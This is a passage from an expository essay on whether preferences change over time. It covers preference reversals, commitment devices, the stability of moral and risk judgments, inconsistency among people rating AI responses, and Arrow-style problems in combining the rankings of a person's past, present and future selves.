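A changed choice counts as a plan reversal only if the person learned nothing relevant in between, and over a week people usually learn something. Suppose Tom is deciding whether to do a chore this Friday or the next. On nine Fridays in ten, postponing it would leave him one unit of utility better off. On the tenth, the following week turns out to be packed, and postponing would leave him 20 units worse off. If he has to fix a plan in advance, he plans to do the chore this Friday, because postponing would leave him 1.1 units worse off on average. If he can decide on the day, when he knows whether the next week is packed, he will postpone it nine times out of ten. He would then look like a procrastinator even though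 his preferences hadn't changed.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove a general result of this kind for people who have a favourite option and like others less the further they lie from it. If new information may have arrived, revised choices rule out time consistency only when the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Experimenters rarely see such a consistent reversal, and a 9% cut in planned work does not show one. To conclude that preferences conflict, researchers must make further assumptions about what people learned, or ask them to price the options, which shows how much each choice matters to them.

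*Time Preferences*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, gives the common reply that changes in people's circumstances should push their choices in both directions, whereas the observed shifts in choice often go one way. Tom's case shows that news can also push choices mostly one way. The reply is stronger over short periods. In an experiment the notes describe, 60% of thirsty people chose juice at once over twice as much five minutes later, but only 30% chose the smaller, earlier drink when both were delayed by another twenty minutes. It is hard to think of news about thirst that would explain this difference.

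People may also plan badly because they overestimate how much free time they will have. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, the economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors separate this optimism from present bias by giving people information about their own past choices. The information should change the expectations of someone who was too optimistic, but not those of someone who was present-biased and already knew their schedule. The results rule out present bias as the only cause of the reversals and are consistent with optimism. To the extent that optimism is the cause, people want the same thing at both times but forecast less accurately when they make the plan.

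### Paying to have fewer options

Some people try to stop themselves from changing a plan. A commitment device is an arrangement that removes or penalises some of a person's later options, such as a savings account that a smoker forfeits if they fail to quit. Someone who expects their preferences to stay the same has no reason to want one, because they expect to choose later what they now think best, and the device could make it harder to respond to new information. A person who wants one therefore probably expects their later preferences to conflict with their current ones. Economists call present-biased people "sophisticated" if they foresee their reversals and "naive" if they don't.

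Augenblick and colleagues offered such a device in week four. Participants could choose whether their advance plan or their later revision would have a 90% chance of counting. When neither option cost money, 59% chose the plan. Two weeks earlier, these people had cut an average of 3.58 tasks from their plans, compared with 0.89 for everyone else. This link suggests that they weren't just indifferent and picking at random, since random picks would not line up with earlier behaviour. It also weakens the explanation from new information, since Tom would want to keep his freedom to decide on the day.

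Demand for commitment was weak, though, and 91% declined to commit when it cost 25 cents. The stakes were also low, since the average revision in the main experiment put off only about two minutes of work. *Time Consistency* also cites two studies from outside the laboratory. In one, 35% of workers accepted a pay scheme that penalised them for missing their own targets. In the other, 11% of smokers took up an account like the one described above.

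Naivety is one explanation for the low demand for commitment. Participants in the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues predicted about three quarters of their actual bias, although the shortfall could be due to chance. But the same researchers cite an experiment in which making people more aware of their bias reduced their demand for commitment. Another explanation is that people value keeping their options open. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, found widespread reversals together with a demand for flexibility.

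Evidence is mixed on whether commitment works. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people proofread better with deadlines they set themselves than with only a final deadline, and better still with evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated the study with adults and did not reproduce the original results.

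### Temptation as error and as preference

Many economists treat present bias as a mistake. In the beta-delta model with δ = 1, Maya prefers the $80 on every day before the $50 becomes available, and switches only when she can have the $50 immediately. That makes her final choice look like a lapse, and people who ask to commit in advance seem to see such choices the same way. On this view, a person's real preferences are those they would have if β were 1.

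Others hold that the later self has a different preference, not a mistaken one. On Monday morning the would-be runner can feel how comfortable the bed is, which they could only imagine on Sunday. Giving all future rewards 75% of the weight they would otherwise have relative to immediate ones (a β of 0.75) breaks no rule of logic at any one moment, and calling it an error assumes that the earlier preference is the correct one. When people ask to be held to a plan, they show that the earlier self foresaw the conflict and disagreed with the later self, but the later self could accept this without changing its mind. When people underestimate their own bias, it is the earlier self who is wrong about what they will later choose.

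One sign that a choice was an error is that the person withdraws it when someone points it out. The experiments described here were not designed to test this. Halevy, like Augenblick and colleagues, did not show participants their earlier answers when they chose again, to avoid prompting them to look consistent. A participant who cut the day's work from 27 tasks to 24 might have restored the three tasks on seeing the original plan, or might have defended the change.

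## How much do tastes, values and moral judgments change over weeks and years?

Present bias makes people change their minds as a reward or chore approaches, but people also change their answers when neither is approaching. Over a week or two, most people repeat their easy judgments but waver on the hard ones. Over decades, their attitudes change more, though earlier attitudes still partly predict later ones.

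### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and six co-authors tested whether people stick to their moral judgments from one day to the next. They recruited members of the public for up to five online sessions, about two days apart on average. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one in each pair should get the only available kidney. They read eight facts about each patient, including the years of life the patient would gain, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

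Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a random order each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Some of these pairs were easy, with seven facts favouring one patient and one favouring the other. Others were balanced. In one of these, patient A drank less and had no convictions, while patient B had two convictions but three children and a healthier weight. The other four facts were the same for both.

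For each pair of patients, the researchers calculated how often a participant departed from their more frequent choice. They call this share response instability. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair, and was lowest for the easy pairs. A person who tossed a coin every time would score only about 34% to 38%, because whichever patient happened to come up more often would count as their usual choice. The highest average, 20%, is therefore more than half of what random choice would produce.

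To find out why answers changed, the researchers used the other pairs to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each fact. From these weights, they estimated how close a call each repeated pair was for that person. Participants changed their answers more often when the call was closer. People who weighed many facts also changed their answers more often than people who relied on a few.

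A participant might also change their whole way of deciding. To test this, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers from each session. They then measured how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice across 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. They call low agreement "model instability". Agreement was lower when the sessions were further apart, which suggests real change rather than careless slips, but the link was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12).

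Models fitted to a single session are also imprecise, and an earlier experiment shows how much answers can vary between sessions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, held up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed answers from 19 people in one version and 52 in another. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs in the larger version, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated pair. Haste does not seem to be the cause, since on one contested pair, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

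In the same version, models fitted to two sessions of one person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Boerstler and colleagues also simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error, and models fitted to them agreed only 89% of the time from session to session, so more than half of the apparent change in real people could come from the fitting. The remaining nine percentage points could reflect changed rules or simple slips. The small gap between 80% and 73% therefore doesn't show by itself that people resemble themselves hardly more than they resemble strangers.

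### Why the answers changed

Keswani and his co-authors divided their participants by whether the instability of their answers and of their models was above or below the median. The 147 people who were stable in both respects tended to simplify over time, giving more weight to the fact they cared about most. Another 55 gave unstable answers even though their models changed little. They weighed many facts in every session, which may have left them with many close decisions. The 153 people who were unstable in both respects changed their weights substantially between sessions. They may have considered each case afresh or answered partly at random.

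Even the tendency to simplify could mean either that people have worked out what matters to them or that they have grown tired of comparing patients. An AI developer would want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but people's choices could be the same in both. *Moral Change or Noise?* therefore recommends collecting people's reasons along with their choices.

Instability also limits how well an AI system can predict what someone will choose. The researchers trained neural networks on some of each participant's own answers and tested them on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. The gap was only five points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model did worse than the individual networks for every group.

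Some of this loss is unavoidable, since no model can predict random answers. A better sign of change is that prediction errors for the most unstable group grew with the number of questions since training. This trend was clear for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, but not the second. Random answering at a constant rate would have kept the errors level, but increasingly careless answers would also have made them rise.

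Moral judgments about other subjects are similarly unstable. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants judged whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. When asked again, 8% to 20% of them reversed their judgment.

### Separating noise from change

Repeating questions both within a session and between sessions, as Birnbaum did with gambles, can help to separate noise from change. Suppose people slip on 10% of answers, and so disagree with themselves on 18% of questions within a session. If they also disagree with themselves 18% of the time between sessions, nothing suggests that their preferences changed. If the figure between sessions is 30%, some preferences probably did. When a preference has reversed, two answers differ unless exactly one of them is a slip, which makes the chance of a difference 82%. If c is the share of preferences that reversed,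 then

$$0.30 = 0.18\,(1 - c) + 0.82\,c$$

and c is about 0.19, or nearly one preference in five.

Both kidney experiments repeated questions within a session, and their main figures combine answers given minutes apart with answers given days apart. The 6% to 20% range therefore measures how often answers vary for any reason, and the share due to changed preferences must be smaller.

The method can also mislead. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes slips look rarer and change look more common than they are. A bad mood that lasts all afternoon will look like a change of preference between sessions. With only two sessions, researchers can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. People who drop out may also be less steady than those who stay. In the larger kidney experiment, two thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions.

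### People who rate AI responses

Developers who train chatbots on human judgments rarely ask the same person about the same responses twice. The newest figures on such repeated judgments come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which tested whether people like responses that draw on an assistant's stored memories of them. Ten participants came back after three days and compared the same pairs of responses without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, although that difference could be due to chance.

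If nobody's preferences changed in those three days, 68% agreement would mean that people answered against their own preference about one time in five. Ten people are too few for a firm estimate. The researchers also chose pairs of responses that differed substantially, so people may be less consistent when the responses are more similar.

Larger datasets contain some repeats and near-repeats. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the ratings differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases. Some of those pairs of requests differed in meaning, but among requests that meant the same thing,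 29% of the paired ratings were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

One person in PRISM rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, survey researchers' term for an answer from someone who has no opinion. Another person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54. This rater may have formed a preference on the spot each time, seeing the reply once as balanced and once as evasive.

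The researchers classified 44 cases in which ratings of an identical item differed, and counted 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They chose these cases because the ratings differed, so the counts don't show how often raters are inconsistent. They also relied heavily on the item's content to classify each case, and nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. For example, they counted an inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about.

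Averaging over many raters may not remove the effect of inconsistent ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 19% of the requests.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices, but on some trials the page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps, and some of their explanations fitted the response they had rejected. This suggests that raters keep poor track of what they chose, but the study didn't measure how often they would change their minds, because they never chose again.

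People can rate other things much more consistently. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators judged the sections of 50 research papers twice, and the rank correlation between the two rounds was 0.89.

### Attitudes to risk over the years

Correlations of this kind are also the usual measure in studies that follow people for years. Researchers score each person on two dates, and the retest correlation shows how well people keep their positions relative to one another. It is 1 if the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that, of two people picked at random, the one who scored higher the first time has a two-in-three chance of scoring higher again.

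A retest correlation does not measure how much any one person changed. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. A correlation of 0.5 could mean that everyone shifted somewhat, that most people stayed the same while a few changed greatly, or that nobody changed and the questionnaire was unreliable.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, separated unreliable measurement from change in data on risk-taking from 579,114 people. They compared correlations over short and long intervals, up to about 20 years. Their model gives the expected correlation after t years as

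$$r(t) = R\,\left[(1 - C) + C\,s^{t}\right]$$

Here R is the reliability of the measure, which is the correlation expected before anyone has had time to change. C is the share of the real differences between people that can change, and s is how much of that share carries over from one year to the next. Suppose R is 0.6, C is 0.5 and s is 0.8. The correlation is then 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten, and it never falls below 0.30. In the actual estimates, too, correlations generally fall over the years but some long-term stability remains.

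Average reliability was 0.61 for people's stated willingness to take risks, 0.60 for their reports of how often they did risky things, and 0.25 for choices between gambles and similar tasks. Reports of smoking were the most reliable, at 0.91. Stated willingness to take risks was most stable in middle age, and somewhat less stable overall than personality traits such as extraversion.

The low figure for gambles mainly reflects imprecise measurement, so it doesn't show that people's preferences change more when money is involved. But *Measuring time and risk preferences* describes two choice tasks with high reliability, and reports that people's discount rates and attitudes to risk were remarkably stable over time. However, different kinds of measure are only weakly related. In data collected by Bagaïni and colleagues, the correlations between what people said about their willingness to take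 risks, what they reported doing and how they chose in tasks were around 0.1 or lower. There may therefore be no single risk preference whose stability researchers could measure.

### The end of history illusion

People seem to expect to change less in the future than they have in the past. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults how important ten basic values, such as security and success, were to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. Thirty-year-olds, for example, expected less change by age 40 than 40-year-olds remembered since age 30. The same gap appeared at other ages, although older people remembered and expected less change. There were similar gaps for personality and for preferences such as favourite music, food and hobbies.

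They argue that this illusion costs people money. In another experiment, people would pay more today for a concert by their current favourite band in ten years than for a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. If their taste in music changes as much in the next decade as it did in the last, they would be overpaying for the future concert.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and his co-authors relied on people's memories of themselves. The researchers had tried to meet this objection for personality by using a survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, people's current personality scores correlated at 0.51 with the scores they remembered and 0.65 with the scores they predicted. The researchers concluded that people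 remember past change fairly accurately and underestimate future change.

That comparison is uncertain because two tests taken ten years apart each contain separate measurement errors, which lower the correlation even if nobody changes. If these errors lowered it by a fifth, the correlation without them would have been 0.65, the same as the predicted correlation. For values, the paper's evidence consists entirely of people's memories and predictions.

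Jarrett also pointed out that "no change" can be the best single prediction even when change is certain. Suppose a woman rates her satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10, and in ten years it is equally likely to be 6 or 8. Her best guess is 7, which is no change, but her rating will certainly change by one point. Quoidbach and his co-authors could partly answer this objection because they had asked another 1,163 people only how much they had changed or would change as a person, without asking in which direction. People still expected less change than others remembered. This question avoids the problem of direction but still relies on memory.

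A later dispute used data on actual change, but only in life satisfaction, which is neither a taste nor a value. A survey asked Americans to predict their satisfaction ten years ahead and questioned them again about nine years later. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people's ratings moved further, up or down, than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, found the same gap on average (0.97 points of actual change against 0.82 predicted), but replied that the illusion did not describe most people. They found that 36% of people expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Younger and middle-aged people also tended to expect more improvement than they got. The illusion therefore seems to be a modest average tendency, and guesses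 like the woman's 7 could account for some of it.

Most of this long-term evidence concerns changes in attitude, which need not involve inconsistency over time. A man who loved risk at 25 and avoids it at 45 may have already wanted, at 25, to avoid it at 45, because he knew he would have children by then. To show inconsistency, researchers would have to ask him at 25 about a particular choice he would face at 45, then ask him again at 45. Researchers in the concert experiment asked people about a choice ten years ahead but did not ask them again ten years later.

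The evidence suggests that people's preferences are partly stable. Over two weeks, whether someone repeats a judgment depends more on how difficult it is than on how many days have passed. Someone who chose between two kidney patients last Tuesday will almost certainly make the same choice today if the case was clear, but may well choose differently if it was close. Over ten years, time matters more, but a person's old answers still predict their present views better than a stranger's answers would.

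## Can the rankings of one person's different selves be combined?

The rankings of a person's different selves can be combined, but no rule for combining them has every property one might reasonably ask for. Majority choice, the most familiar rule, can produce an incoherent ranking from three coherent ones. Suppose Ruth has one sabbatical, in the year she turns 45, and can spend it living abroad, building a house or composing music. She ranks the three options at 30, at 45 and, looking back, at 60.

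| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 30 | Abroad | Building | Composing |
| Ruth at 45 | Building | Composing | Abroad |
| Ruth at 60 | Composing | Abroad | Building |

Two of the three selves prefer going abroad to building, two prefer building to composing, and two prefer composing to going abroad. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among voters in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that each voter has a best option but the group has none. If Ruth takes a majority vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the option she leaves until last will win. If she acted on the majority's preferences, a money pump could exploit her, though it could not exploit any of her selves individually.

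### Arrow's theorem for selves

Majority choice might simply be a bad rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. The rules he studied take one ranking from each voter, possibly with ties, and produce one ranking for the group. With selves in place of voters, his conditions are:

- **Every pattern allowed.** The rule works whatever rankings the selves have.
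- **A ranking as the result.** The rule never produces a cycle.
- **Agreement respected.** If every self prefers x to y, so does the combined ranking.
- **No dictator self.** There is no self whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The combined order of x and y depends only on how each self orders x and y, and not on where they place other options.

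Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and two selves. Majority choice fails only because it can produce cycles. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) proves that any rule meeting the other four conditions will produce a cycle through every option for some pattern of rankings. Such a cycle leaves no option on top, whereas a cycle among only three options could leave a fourth ranked above them.

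The conflict between the conditions is easiest to see with two selves. Suppose Ruth at 30 prefers going abroad to building, Ruth at 60 prefers the opposite, and the combined ranking follows Ruth at 30. By independence, it must do so whenever they disagree in this way, whatever they think of composing. Now suppose Ruth at 30 ranks the options abroad, building, composing, and Ruth at 60 ranks them building, composing, abroad. Both prefer building to composing, so the combined ranking must too. It also puts going abroad above building, so it must put going abroad above composing. Only Ruth at 30 prefers that, so by independence the combined ranking must follow her whenever they disagree in this way too. Similar cases show that it must follow her on every pair of options, which makes her a dictator. A tie between going abroad and building would not avoid this, because going abroad would still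 rank above composing. If the combined ranking had followed Ruth at 60 instead, the same steps would have made her the dictator.

### Values in place of voters

Soon after Arrow published his theorem, others began to apply it within one person, usually treating values or criteria as the voters. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) predicted that people who judge by many criteria will have circular preferences. Someone who prefers whichever option is better on more criteria can cycle just as Condorcet's voters do. This would explain the people who always chose the gamble that paid more on two of the three marble colours. In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to an individual decision-maker in an essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. Nevertheless, Kavka (1991) observes in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic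 than Collective Choice?* that economists and philosophers tend to assume individual choice raises far fewer problems than collective choice.

However, choosing whichever option wins on the most criteria is not very sensible. In *Sources of transitivity*, Muñoz (2022) imagines three philosophers whose work is judged for depth, elegance and funniness. Each philosopher beats one of the others on most criteria and loses to the other on most criteria. But the differences in depth are much larger than the rest, and adding up the scores gives an ordinary ranking. Majority choice ignores the size of the differences, so a slight advantage on two criteria beats an enormous one on the third.

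The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral values. A voting rule has to work for other possible ballots because voters could have ranked the candidates differently. But the facts about two actions settle which is kinder, so those same actions could not have been ranked the other way for kindness. Most of the combinations of rankings that Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle will therefore never arise when weighing values.

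Hurley's argument is weaker for selves at different times. Ruth at 60 could have ranked the same three sabbaticals in another order if her life had gone differently, much as a voter could. Although Ruth will have only one set of rankings over her life, it still matters how the rule would treat others, because she has to choose before she knows her later rankings, and a rule meant for many people must work for many patterns of rankings.

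Some versions of the theorem also apply to a single set of rankings. Instead of independence, they require that if each self ranks A against B the same way it ranks C against D, the rule must treat both pairs alike. This requirement is easy to reject, because it would stop Ruth from giving her older self more say over her pension than over a holiday at 30.

Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, considers a person with several identities, each of which may have no view about some options. Suppose someone prefers w to x and y to z as a parent, and x to y and z to w as a musician. Neither identity has any other preferences, so the two never disagree. But if the person adopts every preference that either identity has, they prefer w to x, x to y, y to z and z to w, which is a cycle.

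Binder proves that such cycles cannot arise if, whenever one identity prefers x to y and another prefers y to z, some identity prefers x to z. We can then safely rank one option above another if at least one identity prefers it and none objects. Selves at different times can also lack preferences about some options. Few twenty-year-olds, for example, have a view about care homes. But in Ruth's sabbatical case, the rule would leave all three options unranked, because at least one self would object to ranking any option above any other.

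### Should one self decide?

Banning dictators makes sense for a country, but a person may think their present self should override their past and future selves. The present self has to act, and under the standard theory of rational choice, people should act on what they believe and value now. Past and future preferences would then matter only as far as the person cares about them now.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects this view, using the example of Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people often take on the values of their workplace. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits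 her now. Pettigrew thinks she should weigh how well each job fits the values she would have while doing it, and also take into account that some of those values are hers now. She can't do this if her present or future values alone decide the matter. A defender of the present self could answer that Aneri may already care about her later satisfaction, and that her present preferences would then include this concern.

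Putting the present self in charge also doesn't give a person one guide over time, because the present self keeps changing. The Monday runner would still plan to run and then stay in bed. A dictator in Arrow's sense would be a single self with permanent authority, as when a fifty-year-old lives entirely by what they wanted at sixteen. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats a person's preferences as the product of many social influences and compares a dictator to a fanatic who responds to only one of them.

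### How much can one person's rankings vary?

A person's selves usually resemble one another more than strangers do, so some patterns of preference may be rare within one life. Ruth's cycle, for example, requires her to change her mind and then change it back. At 30 she prefers going abroad to building, at 45 she prefers building, and at 60 she prefers going abroad again. If she instead changed her mind about each pair of options at most once, Ruth at 45 would agree with her younger or older self about every pair. The majority's ranking would then be the same as hers at 45, so it would contain no cycle.

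Ruth at 45 would then count as a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though her vote has no more weight than the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always copies whoever sits closest to him. He is always on the winning side but has no power over anyone. A "dictator" may therefore be harmless when the possible rankings are limited in this way.

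Majority choice also always produces a ranking when the options lie along a line and each self likes them less the further they are from its favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed this in 1948 for an odd number of voters. If three selves think Ruth should save 5%, 10% and 20% of her salary, the middle option, 10%, wins.

It is unclear how often people's preferences follow these patterns in real life. Temptation can make people change their minds and then change them back, like the runner who sleeps in and regrets it by noon. Long-term studies that question people on only two dates would miss a change that was reversed between those dates.

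Arrow's condition that agreement be respected is less safe than it may seem, because selves can agree by mistake. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Isaak and Jeremy prefer the same restaurant but hold opposite beliefs about what is on the menus that night. If both thought the two possible sets of menus equally likely, Isaak would prefer the other restaurant and Jeremy would be indifferent. Similarly, Ruth at 30 might want to retire to the coast because she expects it to be quiet, and Ruth at 60 because she expects it to be lively. Better information can expose such false agreement, but it need not remove a cycle, because Ruth's three selves could share all their beliefs about the sabbatical and still rank the options as they do.

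### The Borda count

Pettigrew argues that we should give up independence. His example of a rule that violates it is the Borda count. Each self gives one point to its least favourite option, two to the next and so on up to its favourite, and the rule ranks the options by their average scores. Each of Ruth's three sabbaticals gets three points from one self, two from another and one from the third, so all three tie. This is a consistent ranking, though it doesn't tell her which to choose.

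Pettigrew compares two people, here called Sam and Lena, who are choosing among five careers. Each has one present self and two possible later selves, each with an even chance of becoming real.

| Points | Sam now | Sam later (1) | Sam later (2) | Lena now | Lena later (1) | Lena later (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Police | Librarian | Librarian | Police | Librarian | Actor |
| 4 | Librarian | Police | Ranger | Carpenter | Actor | Carpenter |
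| 3 | Carpenter | Actor | Police | Ranger | Police | Ranger |
| 2 | Actor | Carpenter | Carpenter | Actor | Carpenter | Librarian |
| 1 | Ranger | Ranger | Actor | Librarian | Ranger | Police |

Sam and Lena both now prefer police work to being a librarian, and all their possible later selves prefer the opposite. By independence, the combined ranking should therefore order these two careers in the same way for both people. But if the present self gets half the weight and each possible later self a quarter, the Borda count ranks being a librarian above police work for Sam (4.5 to 4.25) and below it for Lena (2.25 to 3.5).

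Pettigrew thinks this difference is reasonable because the other careers give a rough idea of how strongly each self feels. Sam now ranks being a librarian just below police work, but Lena now ranks it last, with three careers between the two. She probably minds the prospect of being a librarian more than Sam does, and a rule that uses only each self's order of the two careers would not reflect this.

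A common objection to the Borda count in elections is that voters can help their favourite by dishonestly ranking its main rival last. Pettigrew replies that a person combining the rankings of their selves uses the true rankings, and nobody has to submit a ballot. The nearest equivalent to dishonest voting would be for Sam to train himself to dislike library work. If he moved it from second place to last, its score would fall to 3 and police work would win. Pettigrew doubts that people can easily change their preferences this way. But his reply is weaker if an adviser has to ask Sam what he wants. If Sam knows that the adviser will combine today's answers with later ones, he has a reason to exaggerate, just as people who expect to change their minds have a reason to pay for a commitment device.

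The result also depends on which options are on the list. If Sam and Lena were choosing only between police work and being a librarian, the Borda count would give each of them a tie. Adding the other three careers breaks the tie in opposite directions for the two of them, even if neither would seriously consider those careers. The number of options ranked between two careers is also an unreliable measure of how strongly a self prefers one to the other. One self might love police work and care little for the other four careers, while another loves all five almost equally, and both could rank them in the same order. Pettigrew therefore regards the Borda count as a possible rule when only the rankings are known, and prefers to combine strengths of preference directly when they are available.

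### How many selves?

Arrow's theorem takes the number of selves as given, but nothing in a person's life determines how many there are. Researchers who can add as many as they like can explain almost any behaviour. Suppose a diner chooses fish when the menu offers only fish and steak, but steak when it also offers salad. No single ranking explains both choices, but two rankings do, one for each menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler point out that one ranking per menu can explain any set of choices. They suggest finding the fewest rankings that explain the choices, and treating the explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

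One might hope to rule out some behaviour by specifying exactly how the selves' preferences are combined. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that this is usually not enough. Without a limit on the number of selves, such models typically have no testable implications. The more reversals like the diner's a person's choices contain, the more selves a model may need to explain them, but with no limit it can always have more. (Economists say that these reversals also violate "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but here the term refers to one person's choices from different menus, whereas Arrow's condition concerns the combining of several rankings.)

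A model with a fixed number of selves can make real predictions. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) describes a person as an impulsive self, a calmer self and a central system that divides resources between them. Under standard assumptions about preferences, the model predicts that neither self will get its favorite of the combinations of goods the person can afford.

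The same problem arises for selves at different times. A researcher could assume one self per year and require each to have a consistent ranking. A cycle in the person's choices that recurred within a single month would then count against the model. But if the researcher could add a new self whenever a choice didn't fit, no choice could count against it. Evidence that a person has changed must therefore come from something other than the choices the change is meant to explain, such as the person's stated reasons or answers to repeated questions.

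### More than rankings

Arrow's theorem excludes only rules that use rankings alone and meet all five conditions. It allows the Borda count, majority choice where preferences vary in limited ways, and rules that use more information than rankings. For example, Ruth's selves could grade each sabbatical excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the rule could rank the sabbaticals by their median grades.

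| | Abroad | Building | Composing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 30 | Excellent | Good | Terrible |
| Ruth at 45 | Acceptable | Excellent | Good |
| Ruth at 60 | Poor | Terrible | Acceptable |
| Middle grade | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

Each self ranks the options as before, but building now comes out on top. With an odd number of selves, this rule satisfies all five conditions when they are adapted to grades instead of rankings.

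Combining grades works only if the grades mean the same thing to every self. Ruth at 60 gives nothing a grade above acceptable, which may mean that she likes all three options less, or just that she has become a harsher judge. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards, so a book she would now call good would later disappoint her. If selves can differ widely in what they require for each grade, an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies again.

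Measuring strength of preference does not solve this problem by itself. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that an impossibility remains even if each person's utilities measure how strongly they prefer one option to another, unless those strengths can be compared between people. Averaging the utilities of Ruth at 30 and Ruth at 60 would likewise require knowing how a unit of utility on one scale compares with a unit on the other.

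## Can the strengths of preferences at different times be averaged?

A person can average the strengths of their preferences at different times if a unit of utility means the same for each of their past, present and future selves. The hardest question for this method is whether it does. Pettigrew has developed the fullest version, which he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution. He likens the present self to a member of a group who makes decisions for the whole group for a while and then hands the job to the next member.

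### Averaging utilities

To use the method, a person lists the ways things could turn out, including the ways their own values could change. For each of these, they take a weighted average of the utilities that their past, present and future selves would give it. They then choose the option with the highest expected average, using the probabilities they believe now:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,\bigl[w_1 U_1(a,s) + \dots + w_n U_n(a,s)\bigr]$$

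Here a is an option, s is one way things could turn out, and P(s | a) is how likely the present self thinks s is if they choose a. U₁ to Uₙ are the person's utility functions at successive times in s, and w₁ to wₙ, which add up to 1, are the weights given to the person's selves at those times. The utility functions can differ from one s to another, because what a person chooses may affect what they come to value.

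Take Aneri's choice between police work and conservation work. Police work is worth 3 to her now, but it would be worth 10 once her values had adapted to it. Conservation work would leave her values as they are, and it is worth 5 to her throughout. Suppose she ignores her past selves, gives her present self the weight w and gives her future self the rest. The averages are then

$$\text{Police: } 3w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 7w \qquad \text{Conservation: } 5w + 5(1-w) = 5$$

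Police work wins only if w is below 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights it scores 6.5, and she should join the police.

The threshold depends heavily on what Aneri expects. If she thinks there is only an even chance that her values would adapt, and police work would otherwise stay at 3, its expected average is 6.5 − 3.5w, which is the higher average only if w is below 3/7. If her values were certain to adapt but police work would then be worth only 5.5, w would have to be below 1/5. Pettigrew's basic rule does not specify the weights, and Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this part of the theory therefore gives people little practical guidance.

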